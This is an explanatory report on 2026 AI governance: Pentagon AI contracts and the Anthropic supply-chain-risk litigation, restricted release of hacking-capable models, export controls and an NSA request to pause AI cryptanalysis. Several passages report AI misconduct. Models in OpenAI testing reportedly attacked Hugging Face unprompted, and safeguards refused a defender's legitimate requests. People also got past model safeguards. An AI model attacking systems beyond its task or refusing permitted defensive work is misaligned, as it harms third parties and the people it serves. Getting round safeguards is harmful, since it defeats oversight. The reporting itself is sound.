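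The contracts leave much of the risk assessment to the companies. They schedule "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which each company predicts the dangers of its own upcoming models so that the Pentagon can "avoid strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that this is a conflict of interest and that the public needs independent assessments. Under the 2026 policy on biological research, researchers also assess their own work first, but a federal panel can audit a sample of their answers. The Intercept describes no such check in the AI contracts.

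Khlaaf had raised a related worry soon after the awards, in comments on the AI Now Institute's website. She said testing and risk assessment usually take much longer than the contracts' schedules allowed, and the Pentagon had just halved the office that oversees operational testing.

The Intercept reports no clause on which version of a model the Pentagon receives or on who may publish test results, though the redacted passages could contain such clauses. This uncertainty also matters to civilian customers, because if military testers found a dangerous ability in their version of a model, the commercial version would probably have it too. Outsiders can't tell whether the contract would require, or even allow, the company to warn anyone.

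The contracts grew over time, and the government blacked out its descriptions of the later deliverables, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. It also blacked out a whole section on "System Oversight" in OpenAI's February amendment. The Google and xAI documents have no section with that title. But The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' contracts for classified networks, so it is too early to conclude that they agreed to less oversight.

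### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

The most disputed page comes from version P00003 of OpenAI's contract, which expanded the 2025 agreement. It requires OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as national security models that "have minimal refusal rates". The page does not list the requests that the Pentagon wanted the models to stop refusing.

Khlaaf told The Intercept that the phrase probably means "little or no safeguards". It could also mean something milder, since an intelligence analyst has good reason to want a model that will summarize a report about a bomb. A company could train a model to do that but still refuse to design a bomb, though the definition doesn't require such refusals.

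OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the wording, OpenAI rejected it, and the signed contract never contained it. The Pentagon's account changed several times. The Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation. Trevor Tiedeman, an assistant to the Pentagon's research chief, then suggested that the document might be a draft but said he was unsure. He promised a full explanation, then stopped replying. Days later, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and the correct one would follow, but gave no date. Finally, a spokesman said the wording did not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI.

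The evidence is mixed. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received is marked as a draft. On February 6, OpenAI and the government also signed a separate document showing that OpenAI agreed to the contents of P00003 that day. But a draft and a final contract can have the same number, so OpenAI may have signed a version without the phrase. The spokesman's statement doesn't settle the matter, because a newer version followed on February 27 and P00003 may no longer count as active. The Pentagon could end the dispute by releasing the signed text.

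OpenAI says the Pentagon asked for a model that rarely refuses. If a company trains most refusals out of a copy of a model, everyone who uses that copy gets a model without those refusals, even for uses the usage policy forbids. The government blacked out the text on "Mission Models" in the February 27 version, so the public can't see what replaced the definition.

### How the models reach military users

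In December 2025, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal for unclassified work, to more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. The portal initially offered only Google's Gemini, then added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on August 31, 2026. According to Vincent, all three are authorized at "Impact Level 5", the highest level for sensitive unclassified data. The authorization covers how securely a system stores and processes data, not how reliable a model's answers are.

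OpenAI deliberated for months over whether its employees would accept the deployment, according to people briefed on the matter in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026). The difficulty was that the Pentagon wanted the model for "all lawful uses", which left OpenAI no room to add restrictions on moral or technical grounds. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it would take part.

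The Pentagon began using Claude in military operations in 2024, according to a court order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Classified work runs on separate networks, and other companies often stand between the developer and the user. One is Palantir, whose Maven Smart System gives commanders a combined picture of intelligence and possible targets. Fortune (2026) describes a small group of infrastructure companies that let agencies run commercial models securely. The founder of one of them put the market at about $2 billion.

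Military-tuned versions vary as much as the settings they run in. ChatGPT Mil is close to the commercial product, while the disputed "Mission Models" would have refused as few requests as possible. An overseer could therefore infer little about a model's safeguards from knowing that it is a military version, and would have to ask about each version separately and again after each update.

### The demand and the refusal

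In January 2026, Hegseth ordered that AI contracts permit "any lawful use." This conflicted with Anthropic's military usage policy, which excluded two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic was then negotiating to expand its 2025 agreement to cover classified networks, and wanted both exclusions in the contract.

On February 24, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until February 27 to accept the clause, according to the court opinion summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused on February 26.

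President Trump and Hegseth responded with three measures, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. They designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security, ordered every federal agency to stop using its products permanently, and banned defense contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. Trump wrote that "WE will decide the fate of our Country" and called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company", according to Axios' *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models* (2026). A senior Pentagon official had earlier told Axios that the problem with Amodei was "ideological". Remarks like these later mattered in court because Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for its views.

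A supply-chain risk designation lets the government exclude a company from defense contracts because its products could create vulnerabilities, for example to spying or sabotage. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on March 3. Three days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days. The department canceled its contracts with Anthropic and told other contractors not to use the company as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

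Yet the Pentagon also required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that, after Hegseth announced the ban, US Central Command used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. Anthropic told the court that the two positions contradicted each other. The government could reply that the military cannot safely remove software from its operations overnight. But a commander who believed that Claude might fail or work against its users would have had little reason to rely on it in the first days of a war.

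### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI signed its own agreement for classified networks on February 27, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed". OpenAI said the agreement excluded mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The Pentagon had just broken with Anthropic over two of these uses.

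The wording of OpenAI's contract helps explain why the Pentagon could accept its limits. The passages OpenAI published allow the department to use the system "for all lawful purposes". They bar the system from independently directing autonomous weapons, but only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. That clause mostly repeats limits that already bind the Pentagon, although it lets OpenAI treat a violation as a breach of contract. Anthropic wanted a prohibition that would apply even if the government considered the use legal.

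OpenAI argues that its exclusions would still apply if the rules changed, because the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when the parties signed it. The published passages only partly support this. They give the date of the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, but elsewhere refer to "applicable law" and "Department policy" without a date. The full contract may be clearer.

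Within days, on March 2, OpenAI and the department strengthened the limit on surveillance by adding a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial sources. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. The clause covers only "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance, so it may not cover information about Americans that the military picks up while watching someone else.

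OpenAI puts more weight on technical limits. Because its models stay in the cloud, the military cannot install one in a drone, which rules out one kind of autonomous weapon. But a cloud model can still suggest whom to attack, and OpenAI's exclusion bars using its models to direct weapons but not to advise the people who fire them.

### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic sued twice on March 9 because the Pentagon had designated it under two laws. It challenged the designation under one of them, a military procurement law, in the district court in San Francisco. Challenges under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. Different judges therefore ruled on much the same events.

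| Date (2026) | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | District court | Blocked the government's measures while the case continued |
| April 8 | D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act |
| August 27 | District court | Overturned the other designation and the ban on government use |
| September 25 | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the designation under the 2018 act, 2–1 |

The spring rulings were both provisional. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that in April the D.C. Circuit weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. The court found that the balance favored the government, but agreed to hear the case quickly. Anthropic had presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth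 hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco examined the government's reasons for its decisions after it submitted the records behind them. "The record is slim," she wrote in August. Vincent reports that she found the Pentagon's actions "illegal and baseless".

The judges in Washington focused more on whether the military could trust the product. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said that "the model is still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In September the two formed the majority, which held that the department had "ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in its systems posed a security risk, and that weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's job. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson,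 who had sharply criticized Hegseth's decision at the hearing, dissented.

Every frontier model is hard to predict, including those that replaced Claude. If unpredictability and a lack of trust in the supplier are enough to designate a company a supply-chain risk, the government could designate any AI company it has a dispute with. CCIA, a technology trade association, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what may count as such a risk. Frazier, in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), objects that the majority took key definitions from a dictionary, although Congress's own words suggest it had other threats in mind.

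On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that the Pentagon skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

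The court had not decided whether to take the case by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch, though three cases are a thin basis for a forecast. Unless the court intervenes, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and those its contractors run for it, despite Anthropic's victory in San Francisco.

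### Replacing Claude

In May 2026, before the courts had resolved its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon signed agreements to use AI on its classified networks with seven companies, which DW lists as Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX. Reflection makes open models. Anyone can download the weights of such a model, so its supplier has even less control over its use than Anthropic had.

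At least one of the seven agreements includes limits similar to those Anthropic wanted. It contains language on human oversight and requires the military to use the tools in ways consistent with constitutional rights and civil liberties, according to an anonymous source in the San Mateo Daily Journal's *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI*. Without the full text, outsiders can't tell whether this language adds anything to existing law.

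On September 10 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told reporters that about 90% of classified work had moved to other suppliers and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. The work that ran through Palantir and Maven had moved months earlier. The 180 days allowed in the March order had run out by September 10, so the military needed more than half a year to replace a single supplier, even under a direct order.

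Michael told Vincent that Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok much faster. As a senior official defending the change, he had reason to present it as a success. Whatever one thinks of the dispute, he was right that the Pentagon, which had relied on one model, would have been in trouble if that model had fallen behind its competitors. But a customer with several suppliers can more easily ignore any one supplier's objections.

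### Who should decide

The government's argument begins with democracy. Voters elect a president, Congress writes the laws and pays for the armed forces, and courts can hear complaints, but nobody elected Anthropic. The government's supporters argue that a company should not be able to forbid a lawful use, least of all during a war. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, filed a brief on the government's side. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that the military faces "operational uncertainty" when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

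Some critics of military AI share part of this view. Khlaaf told The Intercept that she worries when private companies make decisions about warfare that are the duty of states, including which safeguards a military's models should have.

Companies can also easily change their limits. OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses until 2024, and Google dropped its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance a year later. Anthropic had agreed to build prototypes under a contract that mentions "autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that such work casts doubt on the companies' red lines. Her criticism may go too far, since an autonomous system can be a supply truck or a program that sorts documents, but the public has to rely on a company's own account of which uses it rules out.

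One weakness of leaving everything to the law is that the agency that wants to do something often decides whether it is legal, and may do so in secret. In biodefense, for example, CIA lawyers approved the model germ bomb, although a State Department official thought the treaty banned it. With AI, the Pentagon also writes some of the rules, including its policy on autonomous weapons, so a promise to obey department policy offers little protection from the department.

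Anthropic's case rests on the principle that a company may refuse to sell its product for uses it considers unsafe. Thayer accepts that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business". No one seriously disputes that the Pentagon may reject Anthropic's terms and buy from someone else. The harder question is whether the government may then label the company a security risk and order others not to deal with it. OpenAI, which gained from the dispute, told the government that it opposed the designation. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did 149 former judges and a group of former secretaries of the armed services.

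The judges' remarks about unpredictable models also support Anthropic's position. If a model is too much of a "black box" for the Pentagon to trust its maker, that is a reason to keep the model from choosing human targets, whoever supplies it.

The democratic argument justifies the Pentagon in refusing a contract it dislikes, but does not show that Anthropic endangered the supply chain. Anthropic's right to refuse a sale does not make its usage policy an effective form of oversight.

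### What a usage policy can do

Anthropic's usage policy gave it the most influence before it signed. When the company refused the Pentagon's demands, it turned a private negotiation into a public dispute, and Congress, the courts and the press learned what the Pentagon was asking for. OpenAI published parts of its contract the day after signing it, and within two more days it had strengthened the surveillance clause. The dispute probably contributed to both, although OpenAI credits its discussions with the Pentagon. A supplier that loses a contract may therefore still affect the terms its competitors get, but only if it is willing to give up the business and the demand becomes public.

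Once the military has a model, the supplier can object to a forbidden use only if it finds out about it, and Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used its copies of Claude. According to The Intercept, when a reporter asked Amodei whether the military had used his company's tools in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war, he said he did not know. The strike may not have broken Anthropic's policy, which did not forbid using Claude to help people choose targets. But Amodei's answer suggests that Anthropic would not have known about a violation either.

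The EcoHealth Alliance grant posed a similar problem. NIH set a condition on experiments it could not watch and relied on EcoHealth to report the results, much as an AI supplier relies on its customer to report any breach of the supplier's conditions. But NIH could at least stop paying EcoHealth, whereas in a defense contract the party that would break the rules is the one that pays.

OpenAI's arrangement could solve part of this problem. If its filters and cleared staff work on classified networks as the company describes, OpenAI may learn of a violation that Anthropic would have missed. However, its staff could not tell the public about classified work, and the remedy OpenAI names is to end the contract. Anthropic's experience makes that threat less credible, because a company that ends its contract risks losing its other defense business and customers that are defense contractors. OpenAI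 would have a better case than Anthropic had, since it would be enforcing terms that the Pentagon had accepted. But under the D.C. Circuit's September ruling, it could not count on a court to protect it.

The CDC could suspend anthrax work at the Army's Dugway laboratory because the laboratory needed CDC registration. The Pentagon needs no such permission from a civilian agency to run a frontier model on a classified network. Outside assessors now working with some AI companies can test the commercial model, but that does not show them how soldiers use the military version.

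Congress could write Anthropic's two exclusions into law. They would then bind the Pentagon whichever company supplied the model. This would also answer the main objection to letting a company decide, because elected representatives would have chosen the exclusions. Someone with the necessary clearance would still have to check that the military obeyed.

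## Restricted release of models that can find and exploit software flaws

An AI company can limit who its customers are as well as set rules for them. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both limited who could use models that were unusually good at breaking into computer systems.

### Paper, weights and access

An AI company can decide separately whether to release or withhold each of three things, while a biologist who makes a dangerous discovery mostly has only the paper to publish or withhold.

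| What the company releases | What others can do with it | Can the company take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| A paper about the model | Learn how it works and try to build something similar | No |
| The weights | Run the model, retrain it and remove its refusals | No |
| Access to the running model | Use it on the company's terms | Yes, by closing accounts |

The last row applies only when the company runs the model itself, which it does not do for a copy on a classified military network. Anthropic could not shut down such a copy.

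*The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) divides a release decision into what to release, when, and to whom. A company that sells access through the cloud can choose the recipients, which the US government had no way to do with the H5N1 details in 2012.

Staged release of AI models began with GPT-2, a text-writing model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI held back the full version because of "concerns about malicious applications", then released larger versions in stages and the full model that November. Some researchers welcomed the debate, but others, including Zachary Lipton, thought withholding the model was futile or a way to create hype. The main reason for doubt, as Whittlestone and Ovadya explained, is that another group will probably build and release the same thing. They also warned that secrecy could concentrate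 power in a few wealthy laboratories. But they thought a delay could still help if people used it to prepare defenses, as software makers do when someone tells them about a flaw before telling the public.

In 2019 releasing a model usually meant publishing its weights, so OpenAI could delay the release of GPT-2 but could not control what happened afterward. Frontier companies now mostly keep their weights and sell access, which lets them give different customers different abilities for as long as they like. They also have better evidence of danger, because by 2026 they could test whether a model could break into a well-defended system, while OpenAI had to guess how people might misuse GPT-2.

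### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. In the weeks before, it had used the model to find thousands of "zero-days", flaws that a program's developers do not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), the company worried most that the model could also turn such flaws into complete attacks.

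Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model whose skill in security comes from its skill in understanding and changing software. A company that improves a model's programming may therefore also improve its ability to hack, without intending to.

Anthropic did not offer the model to the public. It set up Project Glasswing, which gave access to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic chose the participants and publicly named only the launch partners.

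The National Security Agency (NSA) was one of the unnamed users, according to sources in Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). One source said others in the Defense Department were using the model too. At the time, the department was arguing in court that Anthropic's products threatened national security. CISA, the civilian agency that helps banks and power plants defend their networks, had been briefed by Anthropic on what the model could do but had no access to it two weeks after the announcement, according to Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

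Lowenkron and Anderson report in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House* that a small group from a private online forum got past the restriction and into the model on the day Anthropic announced it.

By late April the government was trying to influence the list. A White House official said the administration opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 organizations. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials feared Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more users without slowing the government's own work. An Anthropic spokesperson replied, "Compute is not a constraint" (Axios, *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026). On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, after several weeks of work with its partners and the US government.

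Later that month, Anthropic gave the public restricted access to similar abilities. It released Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners and Fable 5 to everyone. Fable models have safeguards that block or limit their work in risky areas, and in the latest generation Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anyone who got past Fable's safeguards might therefore gain many of the abilities Anthropic was reserving for its partners.

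### The export controls of June 2026

On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

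Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, reports that an Amazon researcher had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told officials about it. The government reportedly feared that the method gave people Mythos's full hacking abilities. Anthropic countered in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the demonstration found only a few minor software flaws, all already known, which other public models could find without bypassing safeguards. It added that no company can make a model's safeguards perfect, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. The government published neither the order nor its evidence, so outsiders could not tell who was right.

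Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which lets the department require a license when an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

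The law firm Mayer Brown found both the order's scope and its reasoning new. The second ground concerns particular countries, but the order applied to every foreigner. The department had also said in three opinions from 2009 to 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued.

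An earlier rule, from January 2025, had controlled the export of model weights, but the Trump administration chose not to enforce it. In June 2026 the government treated answering foreign customers' requests on computers in the United States as an export, although no weights crossed a border. The Dutch government had similarly stretched export law to cover Ron Fouchier's bird flu manuscript.

The restrictions lasted 18 days. On June 26 Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5, and on June 30 he lifted the controls on both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that in return Anthropic promised to look for and fix security risks, cooperate with the government on procedures for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls. MeriTalk reports that Anthropic also agreed to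 let the government evaluate models before release, and added filters that temporarily sent some routine coding tasks to a weaker model.

After receiving a request rather than an order, OpenAI gave its new GPT-5.6 model first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Earlier in June, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting companies to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Participation was voluntary, but companies had good reason to cooperate after June 12.

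Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block an unsafe release, but wants a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says that without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may be limited to private, one-off orders. Such an order is fast, which matters if a dangerous model is already on sale, but it also makes it hard to tell whether the administration is responding to real danger or pressuring a company it was fighting in court.

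### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's internal safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, set a threshold for the company's next restriction. Under the framework, a model is "Critical" in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that a model called Astra had reached this level. By September 1 it had decided that Astra met the threshold, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). In expert-led tests, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

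At first, only a small group of testers chosen by OpenAI could use Astra for advanced security work. The group included the US government and companies in OpenAI's security program, but OpenAI declined to name the organizations (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*). It is therefore unclear whether any military agency took part.

OpenAI launched the full model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, first for organizations in its Daybreak program for security professionals and then, "in the coming days", for paying customers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from the public entirely, while OpenAI sold Astra widely and relied on safeguards to block its most dangerous uses. In tests of attempts to bypass those safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful requests,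 up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's filters may catch some of the harmful requests that the model does not refuse, but an attacker can also try many times.

OpenAI's Daybreak has two levels of access. Blue, for defensive work, removes the filters around a general model. Red gives approved users models that OpenAI has trained to refuse less. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that, on a set of advanced security requests, the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%, the same model with Blue access 2.0%, and the specialized version available through Red 95.0%. Vetting Red users is therefore one of the main protections against misuse. OpenAI checks their identity, monitors them and requires them to attest to how they will use the model.

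OpenAI widened access again on November 5, when it introduced GPT-6 Cyber for a few Red customers and promised it to the rest within weeks. It also let more organizations and individual researchers test Astra for defensive work (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*).

Vetting customers does not prevent a model from causing harm before its release. In July, models that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, an AI company, without being told to. One of them had never been released, and OpenAI did not learn of the attack for a week. It then paused training new models for two weeks to strengthen its internal controls.

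### Whether defenders gain time

Restricted release is supposed to let defenders repair flaws before attackers get similar tools. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Glasswing's first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in under two months. But Anthropic says the slow part is now checking, reporting and repairing them. OpenAI's *Daybreak* reports that its own work on 65 open-source projects had identified 1,885 issues and produced 661 patches, and that the projects had accepted 458 of those patches. The remaining backlog is probably large, though its exact size is unknown because one patch may fix several issues and some issues may prove harmless.

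When a software maker publishes a patch, attackers can study the change to find the flaw it fixes, then attack anyone who has not installed it, as *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) explains. A hospital that updates its computers slowly could therefore be worse off for a while because someone else found and fixed a flaw.

Defenders are also far from finding every flaw. Shao reports that researchers using GPT-6 Cyber found 81 unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser and built working attacks for 948 flaws in Linux, 588 of them previously unknown. Experts had inspected both programs for years. The Linux total was more than five times the July total with GPT-5.6 Sol. Each new model may therefore expose more flaws in software that researchers had already searched with the previous one, and defenders would again have to repair them before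 attackers could exploit them.

The safeguards can also hinder defenders. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic's models refused Hugging Face's requests for help, so it used an open Chinese model instead. OpenAI has acknowledged that its limits on Astra will also block some legitimate work. Companies have a commercial reason to loosen such limits, since refusals annoy customers. In September, Anthropic updated Fable and Mythos so that some users would see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*. The update may have corrected overly strict filters, but outsiders can't tell without the test results.

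### How soon others catch up

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards. On June 22, intelligence agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand gave a similar warning about AI and cyberattacks, saying "The timeline is not years, it is months" (NTD, *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*, 2026).

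The leading American companies moved at least that fast. OpenAI declared Astra Critical less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and by November Google was offering vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber safeguards. No shared test shows exactly when either company matched Mythos Preview. Anthropic compares its newest model with GPT-6 Cyber on one benchmark, but the two scores come from different tasks.

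These companies also restricted their models, so defenders kept some of their lead. An open-weight model with the same abilities would end that lead. Neither Anthropic nor the intelligence agencies measured how far behind open-weight models were. Hugging Face found one useful in an emergency, which shows that they can help with security work, but not that they can match Mythos Preview. Restricted release is best understood as giving defenders months to repair software, and the benefit depends on how much gets repaired in that time.

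### Who gets the head start

Anthropic had a good reason to begin with large organizations. It estimated that a major attack on most of the partners it added in June could affect more than 100 million people. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a small clinic benefits without using the model, but nobody is checking the clinic's own network. Several of the first partners also sell security products, so early access may give them an advantage over smaller competitors.

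Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers will need the most advanced tools, but by June it had admitted about 200 organizations to its program. To reduce the cost of access, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, mostly for program participants, and OpenAI is offering $1 billion in subsidized access over six months to groups such as local governments, community banks and nonprofits. The money will help most where staff have time to fix the flaws the model finds.

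Early access was also uneven within government, since the secretive NSA had Mythos Preview but CISA, whose job is to help others defend themselves, did not. The NSA both protects American systems and spies on foreign ones, so it can report a flaw for repair or keep it for use against an adversary. Axios could not establish how the agency was using the model. Vetting customers can keep a powerful model away from criminals, but it does not settle how an approved intelligence agency should use it.

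Whittlestone and Ovadya suggested in 2019 that established institutions should govern release decisions, so that a laboratory could not use the fear of misuse as an excuse to keep its advances to itself. But in 2026 the companies chose which organizations got access, and officials pressed for changes in private. Many of the names were secret, so the organizations left out could not find out who had received access before them.

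## The NSA's request to pause AI research on code-breaking

In late 2026, news organizations reported that the NSA had asked leading American AI companies to pause research that could help break encryption, the mathematics that keeps bank logins, private messages and military traffic secret. The companies were already limiting who could use their hacking models. The NSA's request went further because it applied to the companies' own research.

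### The agency's earlier attempts

The NSA breaks foreign codes and protects the US government's own. Until the 1970s, few people outside governments did serious work on codes. That changed in 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University showed how two people could agree on a secret key over a line that anyone might tap. In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, warned the IEEE, an engineers' society, that presenting such work at an upcoming conference could break arms export law. The NSA said he had acted on his own. On the advice of Stanford's lawyer, Hellman presented two students' papers himself so that the students would not risk prosecution.

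In 1978 the government put a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. The order barred him from discussing his invention. The government withdrew it about two months later, after he and his university protested. That year, Justice Department lawyers concluded that the arms export rules violated the First Amendment if they stopped private scientists from publishing ideas about cryptography.

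The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, then tried negotiation. In 1981 a study group that included several academics proposed voluntary prepublication review, in which authors would send papers to the NSA before publishing them. The agency could ask for changes, but the authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Some researchers took part, and the NSA objected to few of their papers.

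Voluntary review worked only if everyone with a copy of a paper kept it private. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle on new ciphers, and Xerox agreed. But a programmer, John Gilmore, got a copy and posted it on the internet. Voluntary review faded as cryptography grew into a large international field.

Export controls lasted longer. For most of the 1990s the government treated encryption software as a weapon and generally let companies export only weak versions. In 1995 a French student broke one of the weak versions in eight days. Foreign firms could sell stronger products, American software makers lobbied against the rules, and judges began to treat computer code as protected speech. The government dropped most of the restrictions in 2000. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many browsers and websites into using the weak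 versions.

Unlike the export rules, which restricted strong encryption itself, the 2026 pause restricts the search for weaknesses in it. The NSA also has fewer people to persuade than in 1981, when it was dealing with academics at many universities who wanted to publish. In 2026 it could approach three companies that own the most capable American models, already keep much of their research secret and want the government's business.

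### From public attacks to secret ones

On July 28, 2026, Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found new attacks on two cryptographic methods. One attack halved the effective key length of HAWK, a candidate for the new US standards for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. The model found it in about 60 hours, after experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. The other was a faster attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a cipher used almost everywhere. Neither attack threatened any system in use.

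The results mattered because they required little expertise. Each cost about $100,000 in computing, and the researchers who supervised the model were not experts in the kind of cryptography it attacked. The model devised the AES attack in a week, but two people then needed nearly a month to convince themselves it was correct.

Anthropic gave the US government advance copies, so an informal prepublication review was already under way. The company also asked what researchers should do if a model found a flaw with immediate real-world effects, and thought that academia, government and industry should all help answer that question.

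*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that, in private talks with the government, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google said they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause this research.

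*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report in Geo News, says that Anthropic had been in a "holding pattern" on this work since October and that Google nearly stopped its own in November. OpenAI also paused, but the report does not say when.

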